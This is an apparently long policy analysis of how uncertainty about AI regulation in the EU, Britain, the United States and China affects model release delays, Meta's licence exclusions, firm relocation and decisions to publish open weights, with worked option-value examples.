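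Firms that sell compliance tools depend on the rules taking effect. When the EU moved the start of most duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, these firms' customers could put off buying for another sixteen months. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a brief from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, called the proposed delay understandable but warned that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility. The next start-up selling such tools may find it harder to persuade investors that a deadline will hold.

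Unsettled policy may even help lagging firms. Keum (2020), in *Policy Uncertainty, Technological Competition, and Industry Dynamism*, proposes that uncertainty gives these firms a chance to overtake the leaders, and found that they innovated more relative to leaders when Baker and colleagues' newspaper index of policy uncertainty was high. The index also rises in recessions, which may affect leaders and lagging firms differently. A lagging firm can be a large company with money and lawyers, so the result is weaker evidence that a start-up with one product would benefit.

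## Late release in Europe and moves to other countries

Besides favouring incumbents, uncertainty about rules is supposed to move activity to other countries, which could mean several things. A start-up in Lyon that makes screening software could move to Boston. It could also stay in Lyon but go without funding because an American fund backs a company in Boston instead, as some funds seem to have done after the GDPR took effect. An American company could launch its screening tool in France six months later than at home, or never launch it there.

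If the start-up moves, France loses jobs and tax revenue, but French employers can still buy the tool. If an American tool arrives late, no French jobs disappear, but French employers have to wait while their American competitors use it. A late release is closer to no release for AI than for most products, because a six-month delay can use up half or more of the time before a better model comes out.

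### Counting late releases

Late releases are the easiest of these shifts to count because companies announce their launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

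The study counts 68 delays and non-releases in total. This roughly equals 11% of 375 for the EU plus 7% for the UK, so a release that was late or missing in both places seems to be counted twice. That would mean about 41 cases in the EU and 27 in the UK, so at least a dozen releases must have reached the UK on time but not the EU.

The best models mostly reached Europe on time. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The EU waited once, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in its web app there 71 days after the American launch in March 2024. European developers could build the model into their own products from the first day, so the delay mattered much less to them than to people who wanted to use the app.

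Delays became rarer over time, and the study found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest this may be because the companies had grown from research organisations into businesses with compliance staff and a stronger motive to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models. Only the second reason concerns regulatory uncertainty. The finding of no delays also depends on how the study defines a delay. In April 2026 Meta put its Muse Spark model into its assistant in the United States first and said other countries would follow in the coming weeks (Linington, 2026). The study apparently didn't treat a gap like that as a delay.

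By then, more of the obstacles to European access came from the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic offered a few models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. US export controls then made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its widely available Fable model for almost three weeks in June 2026. The researchers think American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

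### How the researchers assigned causes

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, but said other causes may have contributed. Nine cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, and the other three are unaccounted for.

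Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models. The total of 56 includes both cases where a regulator objected to something a company was doing and cases where the company held back because it didn't know whether the regulator would object, so it can't show how many releases uncertainty delayed.

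Public sources also tend to repeat what companies say about themselves. A company short of chips has a motive to blame a regulator instead, because that is less embarrassing and might help change the law. The share of cases attributed to regulation is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, although a company in delicate talks with a regulator might prefer to say nothing.

The stated reason for a late release can be hard to check, as with OpenAI's voice mode for ChatGPT. In autumn 2024 OpenAI held the feature back from the EU, and press reports linked the decision to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that the ban covers only workplaces and schools. The ban also wasn't due to apply until February 2025. OpenAI announced the European launch on 22 October, although the law hadn't changed. Its lawyers may have needed time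 to work out how far the ban reached, in which case the unclear wording would have held up the launch, but the delay could equally have had another cause.

Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after the Irish data protection authority expressed concerns, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The reason for this delay is easier to establish because Google isn't the only source for it.

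The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This counts against the claim that uncertainty does the most damage, because the Act was unsettled for most of the period after 2021, while the text of the GDPR had been final since 2016. But a final text can become unsettled again when technology changes. For example, the GDPR's negotiators did not have to decide whether a company could train a language model on its users' old posts.

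The AI Act may also have come too late to affect these releases. Its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, when models launched in 2023 were mostly out of date. The Commission's powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market began after the study ended (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

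### The same privacy law in Britain and the EU

Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the main difference is who interprets the text. Britain has one authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, while each EU country has its own and Germany also has one for each state. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, counts up to 46 potentially different interpretations when Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are included.

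Companies face less confusion than that number suggests, because each deals mainly with one lead authority. But other authorities can object, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, then settles the dispute. The authorities do disagree, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular in early 2025 and the Italian authority banned it while the French and Spanish authorities opened investigations.

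The same Meta plan ran into trouble under both systems. In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, going back to 2007, unless they objected. It relied on "legitimate interest", the legal ground that had puzzled start-ups in 2018. On 6 June the campaign group noyb, led by Max Schrems, whose earlier case had brought down the Privacy Shield, complained to 11 national authorities. On 14 June Meta announced a pause. Arnal describes this as a response to a request from the Irish authority, while Axios reported that Meta "was ordered" to stop. Britain initially paused the plan too.

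On 13 September, three months after the pause, Meta announced that it could go ahead in Britain. It had made objecting simpler and given users more time to do so. The British regulator praised the changes but didn't formally approve the plan, and Meta still had to be able to show that it complied. Meta went ahead once it had a fairly good idea of what the regulator wanted, even though it lacked legal certainty.

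In the EU, the Irish authority referred the general questions to the Board, which published its opinion on 17 December, six months after the pause. Under the opinion's three-step test for legitimate interest, a company must identify the interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that users' rights don't outweigh it. The Board left each case to the national authorities, so the opinion did not settle whether Meta's training was lawful. Meta planned to start training on EU posts on 27 May 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Meta limits AI features in EU over Llama 4 licensing*, more than eight months after it got the go-ahead in Britain.

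In both places, Meta eventually planned to use adults' public posts on the same legal basis. If the rule turned out about equally strict, the extra eight months seem to result from slow interpretation. Arnal draws this conclusion and blames the EU's implementation of the GDPR, rather than the GDPR itself, for holding back innovation. This is probably the clearest evidence in AI that uncertainty about a rule can delay a company when the rule stays the same.

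The wider comparison between Britain and the EU is less clear. The 2026 study attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to both slower clarification and more aggressive enforcement, and a company that fears a tougher regulator is responding to stringency rather than uncertainty. Meta had reason to fear enforcement, since the Irish authority accounted for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU in its 2023 report, and most were against Meta.

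Meta could also account for much of the gap between the EU and the UK. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest overall rate of the four companies. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, it would account for about 10 of the 15 or so extra delayed or withheld releases in the EU.

Even with faster answers, 7% of releases in Britain were still late or missing. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). EU rules may have caused some of the British delays, because a company that treats Europe as one region may launch in London and Paris on the same day. In that case, the British rate would overstate the effect of British regulation, and the comparison would understate the damage from the EU's approach.

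### What Meta withheld and what it later released

In July 2024, a month after pausing its training plan, Meta announced that it wouldn't release its multimodal models (those that also handle images, audio and video) in the EU. It still offered European companies a larger Llama 3 model that handled only text. Meta didn't explain why it treated them differently, and doubt about training on European posts doesn't quite account for the difference, since it should affect text models too. Photographs may be the harder problem because people are often recognisable in them, and the study's finding about images and video also suggests this.

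Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, granted no rights over its multimodal models to individuals living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the download pages also blocked access from the EU. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 3.3, although the model handled only text. When ptrdvn asked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whether the clause applied, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's team replied that the model was text only. The terms for Llama 4, preserved by ScanCode LicenseDB, contain the same exclusion. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* reported in April 2025 that EU companies and residents couldn't use the models.

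The exclusion did not stop people in the EU from using products that other companies had built on the models. A company based elsewhere could sell such products in the EU, and could even have its EU-based developers build them, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. In July 2024 Meta had suggested that foreign companies might be unable to offer such products in Europe, but the final terms allowed them to.

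The licence terms were still harsh for European start-ups. A company in Lyon couldn't use Llama 4 to build a screening tool that reads scanned CVs. A competitor in Boston could build one, hire engineers in Lyon to do it, and sell it to French employers. The clause therefore put most of the loss on French developers rather than French customers.

Meta's consumer assistant also came late to Europe. It launched in the United States in 2023 and began to reach 41 European countries in March 2025. Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" for the wait in *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The European version offered text chat but no image generation.

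| Date | What Meta released | What people and firms based in the EU could use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 weights | The text models, plus other firms' products built on the multimodal ones |
| March 2025 | Meta AI assistant in Europe | Text chat in six languages |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 weights | Other firms' products built on the models |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer weights | The whole model, including images |

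The last row marks a change because Muse Glimmer's licence doesn't exclude anyone by location. Meta released this small multimodal model, which people can run on their own computers, under Apache 2.0, a standard open licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The release gave European developers an open multimodal model from Meta on the same terms as everyone else, just over two years after Meta's July 2024 announcement.

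In October 2026 Meta also published the weights of the much larger Muse Spark Open, with conditions (Chen 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). It kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the AI Act's exemption for open models rewards this split. By late 2026, European rules were therefore giving Meta a reason to publish some weights.

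### Caution or bargaining

Many European policymakers believe that American companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA. On this view, companies withhold products so that voters and businesses will press the EU to relax its rules, and they complain about uncertainty for the same reason.

Meta's behaviour gives some support to this view. In September 2024, the month it released Llama 3.2 with the exclusion, Meta drafted an open letter calling for regulatory certainty. More than 50 companies signed it, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify, warning that Europeans would otherwise miss out on technology that the rest of the world was building on. The licence also hurt European developers most, and governments listen to them.

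Meta gave its model weights away, so it also lost no licence fees by withholding them from companies in the EU. OpenAI sells subscriptions and loses money when a feature is missing, and its voice mode reached the EU quickly. CEPA expects most companies to find Europe too lucrative to ignore, so a long boycott by a firm with paying customers seems unlikely. Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It later opened them to English-language Mac users there and planned to bring them to European iPhones in April 2025.

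But Meta also had real legal trouble. It had already paused its training plan, received dozens of questions from regulators across Europe and paid large fines in earlier cases. Meta said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. If so, Meta may have faced the most legal risk of the three, or it may have been the most cautious.

Meta's later behavior also fits the bargaining view poorly. If Meta had been holding out for a softer law, it should have kept the exclusion until it got one. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute) reports that in summer 2026 the European Parliament was still considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI. Meta released Muse Glimmer that August. Meta may still have been bargaining earlier and given up because the tactic wasn't working, since European developers could download capable open models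 from Chinese companies instead.

Both explanations can be true, because a company with a genuine legal worry also has good reason to make the consequences as visible as possible. The claim about uncertainty depends on whether the company would have launched on time under clear rules, which can't be settled from a press statement. In Britain, where the regulator gave Meta an answer within three months, the licence contained no exclusion, which suggests that the legal worry was real.

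European officials also dispute that the delays do much harm. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might come "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" if the EU could be sure that they were good for people. By that standard, the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus was acceptable, but two years without an open multimodal Llama was too long.

### Firms that say they will leave and firms that left

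A few firms told appliedAI in 2022 that they might leave the EU, but only one move is documented, that of a start-up that a venture fund took to the United States. The account of the move comes from the fund, whose opinion of the AI Act may have influenced the decision more than the founders' experience of it.

Many European start-ups moved abroad long before there was an AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that between 2008 and 2021, close to 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe that went on to be worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the United States. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, near the end of that period. Draghi attributed the moves to founders wanting American venture capital and a larger market. Any count of AI companies that left after 2021 would include many that would have left without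 the Act.

A company can also move its headquarters without moving many jobs. American investors often prefer to own shares in an American company, so European founders set up a new parent company in the United States and make the old one its subsidiary. A database would record this as a relocation even if the engineers stayed in Europe.

Moving doesn't get a company out of the AI Act either. The Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the seller is based, and the GDPR works in much the same way. If the Lyon start-up moved to Boston and kept its French customers, it would have the same high-risk duties. It would escape them only by giving up those customers, who may account for most of its sales. A firm that wants to avoid an unsettled European rule would do better to stay in Lyon and sell to Americans first.

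Meta's licence, by contrast, depended on where a company had its main place of business. A start-up that moved from Lyon to London in 2025 could have used Llama 4 and kept selling to the same French employers. The advantage of moving would have come from Meta's response to European law, not from a duty in the law itself.

Company registers could show whether the Act drove firms out. A researcher could take European software companies founded before April 2021, separate those whose products were on the high-risk list from the rest, and compare how many in each group later moved or came under an American parent company. If uncertainty about the Act mattered, departures should have risen more among the high-risk firms, and before 2024, while the text was still unsettled. The method would miss companies that European founders started abroad.

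## Publishing model weights when the rules may change

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Other responses to unsettled rules are easier to reverse. A start-up that moves from Lyon to Boston can return, and Meta could drop its exclusion of EU companies when it released Muse Glimmer. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but many people already had one and kept building on it. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight models for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back once they were out.

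The start-up with the screening tool also faced an irreversible decision, but it could never lose more than the 10 it had spent. A developer that publishes weights has no such limit, because the copies keep working even if the developer abandons the model. If a later rule makes the developer liable for what people do with those copies, it could owe far more than the release earned. If it hosts the same model on its own servers, it can stop most of the damage by switching the model off.

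### Publish now or wait a year

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. The training money is gone whatever happens next, so only the release matters. Publishing the weights will earn 5, for example because people who like the model then buy other services from the developer. But there is a 30% chance that in a year the government will adopt a strict rule making developers pay for harm that others do with copies of their models. That would cost this developer 20. (Both figures are in today's money.)

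Publishing now is worth 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1. If the developer waits, it learns the rule before deciding. Under a strict rule, it keeps the weights private and loses nothing. If there is no strict rule, which has a 70% chance, it publishes a year later and earns 5. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 ÷ 1.1 = 3.18.

Now suppose the strict rule would cover only weights published after it takes effect. Publishing now earns 5 for certain, while waiting is still worth 3.18. The rule is as harsh and as likely as before, but the developer now publishes immediately instead of waiting.

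| What the developer expects | Publish now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a strict rule that covers weights already published | −1 | 3.18 |
| 30% chance of a strict rule that spares them | 5 | 3.18 |
| No strict rule | 5 | 4.55 |

If the rule would cover earlier releases, even a 3% chance of it makes waiting the better choice for this developer, compared with 12% for the start-up's screening tool, because the possible loss is four times what publishing earns. If the rule might spare earlier releases, the developer would publish at once only if it thought the chance of that was at least about 70%. Bernanke's bad news principle implies that reducing the worst outcome would also encourage publishing, and with a liability of about 6 instead of 20, the developer would publish at once.

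Models also age quickly, but this is a reason to publish now only if publishing makes money on average. At a 30% risk it doesn't, so a model that will be worthless in a year stays unpublished. At a 10% risk, publishing now is worth 3 and waiting is worth 4.09 if the model keeps its value, so the developer should wait unless the model would lose more than about 27% of its value in a year. Many leading models probably lose more than that. If a model has a very short life, the developer should publish now whenever the risk is below 25%.

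The developer can also sell hosted access to the model now and publish the weights later if the strict rule doesn't come. If a year of hosting earns 1, this option is worth 4.18, more than waiting without hosting.

Legislators rarely punish something that was legal at the time, and the US Constitution forbids it in criminal law. But a rule can affect earlier releases without being openly retroactive, for instance by covering any model that is still available to download. A court can also decide, years later, that publishing a model without certain tests was negligent under laws that already existed. Developers can meet some new requirements after release, but not others. For example, a developer that published weights in 2024 can still write the training data summary that the AI Act requires, but it can't add safeguards to copies other people have already downloaded.

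### Who answers for a modified copy

Publishing model weights is much riskier under a rule that holds the original developer responsible for copies that other people have retrained, because the developer doesn't know who will change the model or how.

California came close to adopting such a rule. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill whose final version covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

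Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software and most retrained copies. A firm that retrained the model would have become responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent over $10 million. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour used earlier, that much computing costs about $17 million. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for almost every modified copy.

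The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. Legislators narrowed this to copies that the developer controls, but the duty of care still extended to modified copies. Critics, including Meta, argued that this would discourage open release. Supporters answered that the bill asked for reasonable care, not a guarantee. Both could be right, since a developer can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable until one has ruled.

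Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. For almost eight months, developers had not known how the state would settle a question that could decide whether publishing a model was worthwhile. Meta kept publishing during that time, releasing Llama 3.1, its largest open model until then, in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 four days before the veto. The largest of these models took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the bill's threshold, so the releases show only that the bill didn't deter Meta from publishing models it wouldn't have covered.

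The AI Act raised the same problem for firms that modify someone else's model, since they couldn't tell when their changes would make them its "provider". The July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, close to California's threshold.

A firm below the line has no provider duties for the model, but the original developer may still have some. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce the risks that come from a model's use, even if they publish it under an open licence. It is still unsettled how far that duty extends to a copy that someone else has retrained.

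The two kinds of doubt change different numbers in the example. If people who modify a model might become providers, fewer of them will build on it, and the 5 that publishing earns will shrink. If the original developer might be liable for their modified copies, the liability of 20 becomes larger or more likely. SB 1047 mostly threatened to raise the expected liability, while the AI Act, until July 2025, mostly threatened to reduce the earnings from publishing.

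OpenAI published its open-weight models on 5 August 2025, a few days too late to get the extra time the AI Act gives models already on the market. It apparently didn't think the extra time was worth an earlier release, perhaps because the open licence already exempted it from most of the paperwork.

### Two hosted models that went offline

A developer can withdraw a hosted model and later restore it, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

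In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called a worldwide licence requirement of this kind "without precedent" and warned that the same reasoning could be applied far beyond one or two developers' models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The order came as a letter to a single company, so nobody could wait or hurry in anticipation of it. Any uncertainty it caused came afterwards, when other developers had to wonder whether they would get a letter too.

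The order could work only because Anthropic hosted the models. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, it could have taken down the download page in June, but everyone who had the files would have kept them. A bank in Paris that had built a service on Fable 5 lost the model for almost three weeks, whereas a bank that had downloaded an open model would have kept it. Because published weights cannot be recalled, publishing them is dangerous for the developer but protects its customers from sudden changes in the rules, so an unpredictable government may make open models more attractive to those customers.

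In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. Such an exemption gives developers a reason to publish, but few companies that sell access to a model would give it away to avoid applying for a licence.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

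Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its "Head of Strategic Futures", posted a comment about it. He thought K3 was about as good at programming as the best public models from early 2026, and was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed such releases. He expected the Trump administration to see Chinese models as a threat, but thought it could deter their use without a ban by warning that they might contain backdoors, or hidden ways in for an attacker. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off", he wrote, as quoted by Dellinger (2026) in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*.

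Ball was describing uncertainty as a policy tool. There would be no rule and so no compliance costs, but banks and hospitals would still drop the models because they couldn't tell what a regulator might later hold against them.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, responded that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". If a vague warning can drive customers away from open models, closed laboratories can gain even without a new law. Ball replied that he was predicting what officials might do, not advocating it. Neither man was neutral, since Ball's employer earns its money from closed models and Dellinger mentions reports that Sacks has nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

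Officials were already discussing something like what Ball predicted. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report of 20 July, describes plans to combine regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence.

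Four days after the Axios report, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find more flaws in a model they can examine.

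None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Some had more to gain than others. Nvidia, for example, sells chips and benefits from every additional model that needs them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit well with the idea that it wanted doubt to scare customers away from open models, though it may have signed partly to end bad publicity. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recalls that coverage had quickly focused on the absence of the three leading laboratories. Google also signed late, but Anthropic didn't sign.

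Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had never asked for a ban on open models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted export controls on powerful chips, measures against copying, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick was unconvinced and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. However, testing before release lets a developer learn the result while it can still withhold the weights.

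The signatories wanted the government to hold off. Postponing a rule normally keeps a government's options open, just as postponing an investment does for a firm. With open weights, a government that waits loses some options, because a restriction adopted in 2027 can't recall a model published in 2026. A government that bans open models too early can repeal the ban, although developers that gave up in the meantime may not return.

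The dispute has not produced a rule. As of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over the copying allegations, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American open models. In November officials were discussing whether to make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two Republican House committee chairs were also investigating companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash.

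Ball was therefore roughly right about the method, but there is little evidence on whether it works. In October, the three most used models were Chinese on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many models, so months of threats hadn't driven those developers away. This is weak evidence about banks and hospitals, the firms Ball had in mind. The ranking also measures how much text a model processes rather than what customers pay, so cheap models rank high. Airbnb stressed to Reuters that it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them only through approved US-based providers. A company might say this because it expects a rule or just because it wants to avoid bad publicity.

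### China's own undecided rules

Chinese developers also face uncertainty at home. In July 2026 officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). ChinaTechNews' summary of the same report, *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), says the limits might extend to open models, might apply only to future ones and might never be introduced. Trivium China's podcast hosts called a possible clampdown on weights "a huge deal", because Chinese models have spread around the world through free downloads.

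In a speech in Shanghai later that month, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and also for security and control. Some observers took the call for open source as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. He concludes from the speech that the government wants open source as well as security and control, and hasn't decided how to balance them.

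Webster thinks Beijing has good reasons to tolerate open releases. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end this tolerance, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need costly hardware. A growing risk of cyberattacks on China seems more likely to change officials' minds, and that may happen soon. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

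On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would also restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, or weights. But the controls would not apply to models already published, and future open releases would qualify for automatic licences.

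The draft therefore says that the rule won't apply retroactively. On its own, this would encourage developers to rush to publish before the rule takes effect, as in the second row of the table. The automatic licences remove most of the reason to hurry, because developers expect to be able to publish afterwards too. Some reason remains because the ministry says it will adjust the list as technology develops, and a government that issues licences automatically this year can start reviewing applications next year.

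China also treats open release slightly worse than hosting. A company needs no licence to let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a state news agency report. The US order to Anthropic instead treated a foreigner's access to a hosted model as an export. A developer would therefore have no single way of releasing a model that suited both governments equally.

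China's Ministry of Commerce announced the draft in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which requires companies to register before exporting a listed technology, even if they have already begun, until the final list takes effect. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public at about the same time. One release isn't evidence of a rush, but it suggests that the draft didn't make Z.ai stop.

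### Releases that kept coming

Open releases showed no sign of becoming rarer among the leading models in 2026, even though both governments were considering restrictions. Chinese developers published DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, Meta went back to publishing weights, and Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI also offer open models. If doubt about future rules kept developers from publishing, there should have been fewer open releases that year.

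These releases are less of a problem for the option theory than they seem. The American proposals mostly targeted companies that use Chinese models, and the Chinese draft would have left published weights alone. Neither government was threatening to make developers pay later for models they published now. A developer could reasonably put its risk of a large liability far below 25%, and in the example, publishing is the better choice for a model that will soon be out of date.

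The list of releases also leaves out models that developers held back, such as Meta's Muse Wonder, and outsiders can't tell how much the law influenced those decisions. Developers can have good commercial reasons to keep a model closed under any rules. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access, so their earnings from publishing, the 5 in the example, would probably be a large negative number. No promise about future liability would change that.

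Ball's explanation of why Chinese laboratories publish their weights is also commercial. He argues that they are behind, and that few people would pay for a Chinese model that isn't among the best. Webster adds that open release brings start-ups attention from investors and engineers, and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve users and train the next model at the same time. If Chinese developers catch up or get more chips, they may start closing their best models even without restrictions from Beijing, and a researcher who looked only at the dates could easily attribute the change to the October draft.

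Fear of copying is another commercial reason to withhold weights. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of building K3 this way from Anthropic's models. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and called distillation common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Anthropic said in October that it had found copying attempts on an industrial scale, and it stopped letting users edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. A company that guards its model's answers this closely is unlikely to publish the weights, which would let rivals copy the whole model.

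Uncertainty seems to hold back large developers more than small ones. The example assumes that the developer can pay a liability of 20. A start-up that would go bankrupt after losing 6 has only 6 to lose, so publishing now is slightly better for it than waiting. An incumbent with large revenues would have to pay the full 20, so it should wait. Similarly, in the token sales of 2017, large banks stayed away while firms with less to lose went ahead. Having less to lose may be one reason why start-ups such as Moonshot publish their best models while Google keeps its best closed, although Google's revenue from selling access would be reason enough.

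Uncertainty could still hurt small firms that build on open models. A start-up that makes software for banks might avoid K3 because the banks would, and pay more for a closed American model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. If fear of liability is holding American developers back, such a law should lead them to release the weights of more models. It would have much less effect on developers that keep their weights closed to protect their revenue.

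## Ways to settle expectations

A government can make a coming rule easier to predict without making it milder. Firms may not know whether legislators will adopt a rule, what it will require, when it will start or how strictly authorities will enforce it. Each of the usual remedies settles only some of these questions.

| Instrument | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early guidance | Content | Whether courts and other authorities will agree with it |
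| Regulatory sandbox | Content, for the firms inside | Content, for everyone else |
| Safe harbour | Enforcement, for firms that meet the conditions | Anything the conditions don't cover |
| Grandfathering | The treatment of products already on sale | What the next version will have to do |
| Fixed review date | When the rule can change | How it will change |
| Postponement | The start date, if firms believe the new one | Content, unless somebody fills it in meanwhile |
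| One national law | Whose rules apply | Everything, until legislators adopt it |

### Guidance, safe harbours and review dates

Early guidance helps most when a firm cannot wait, for instance because its money is running out. Suppose the government announces today which rule is coming. The start-up with the screening tool then builds it only if the rule is lenient, so it has an even chance of gaining 6, which is worth 3. Without the announcement, a start-up that could wait a year would expect 2.73, so the announcement adds 0.27. One that had to launch now or never would expect only 1, so the announcement adds 2.

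Unlike official European standards, codes of practice under the AI Act carry no presumption that a company complies, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A firm that follows a code or a guideline knows what one authority thinks, but it may still have to prove that it complies.

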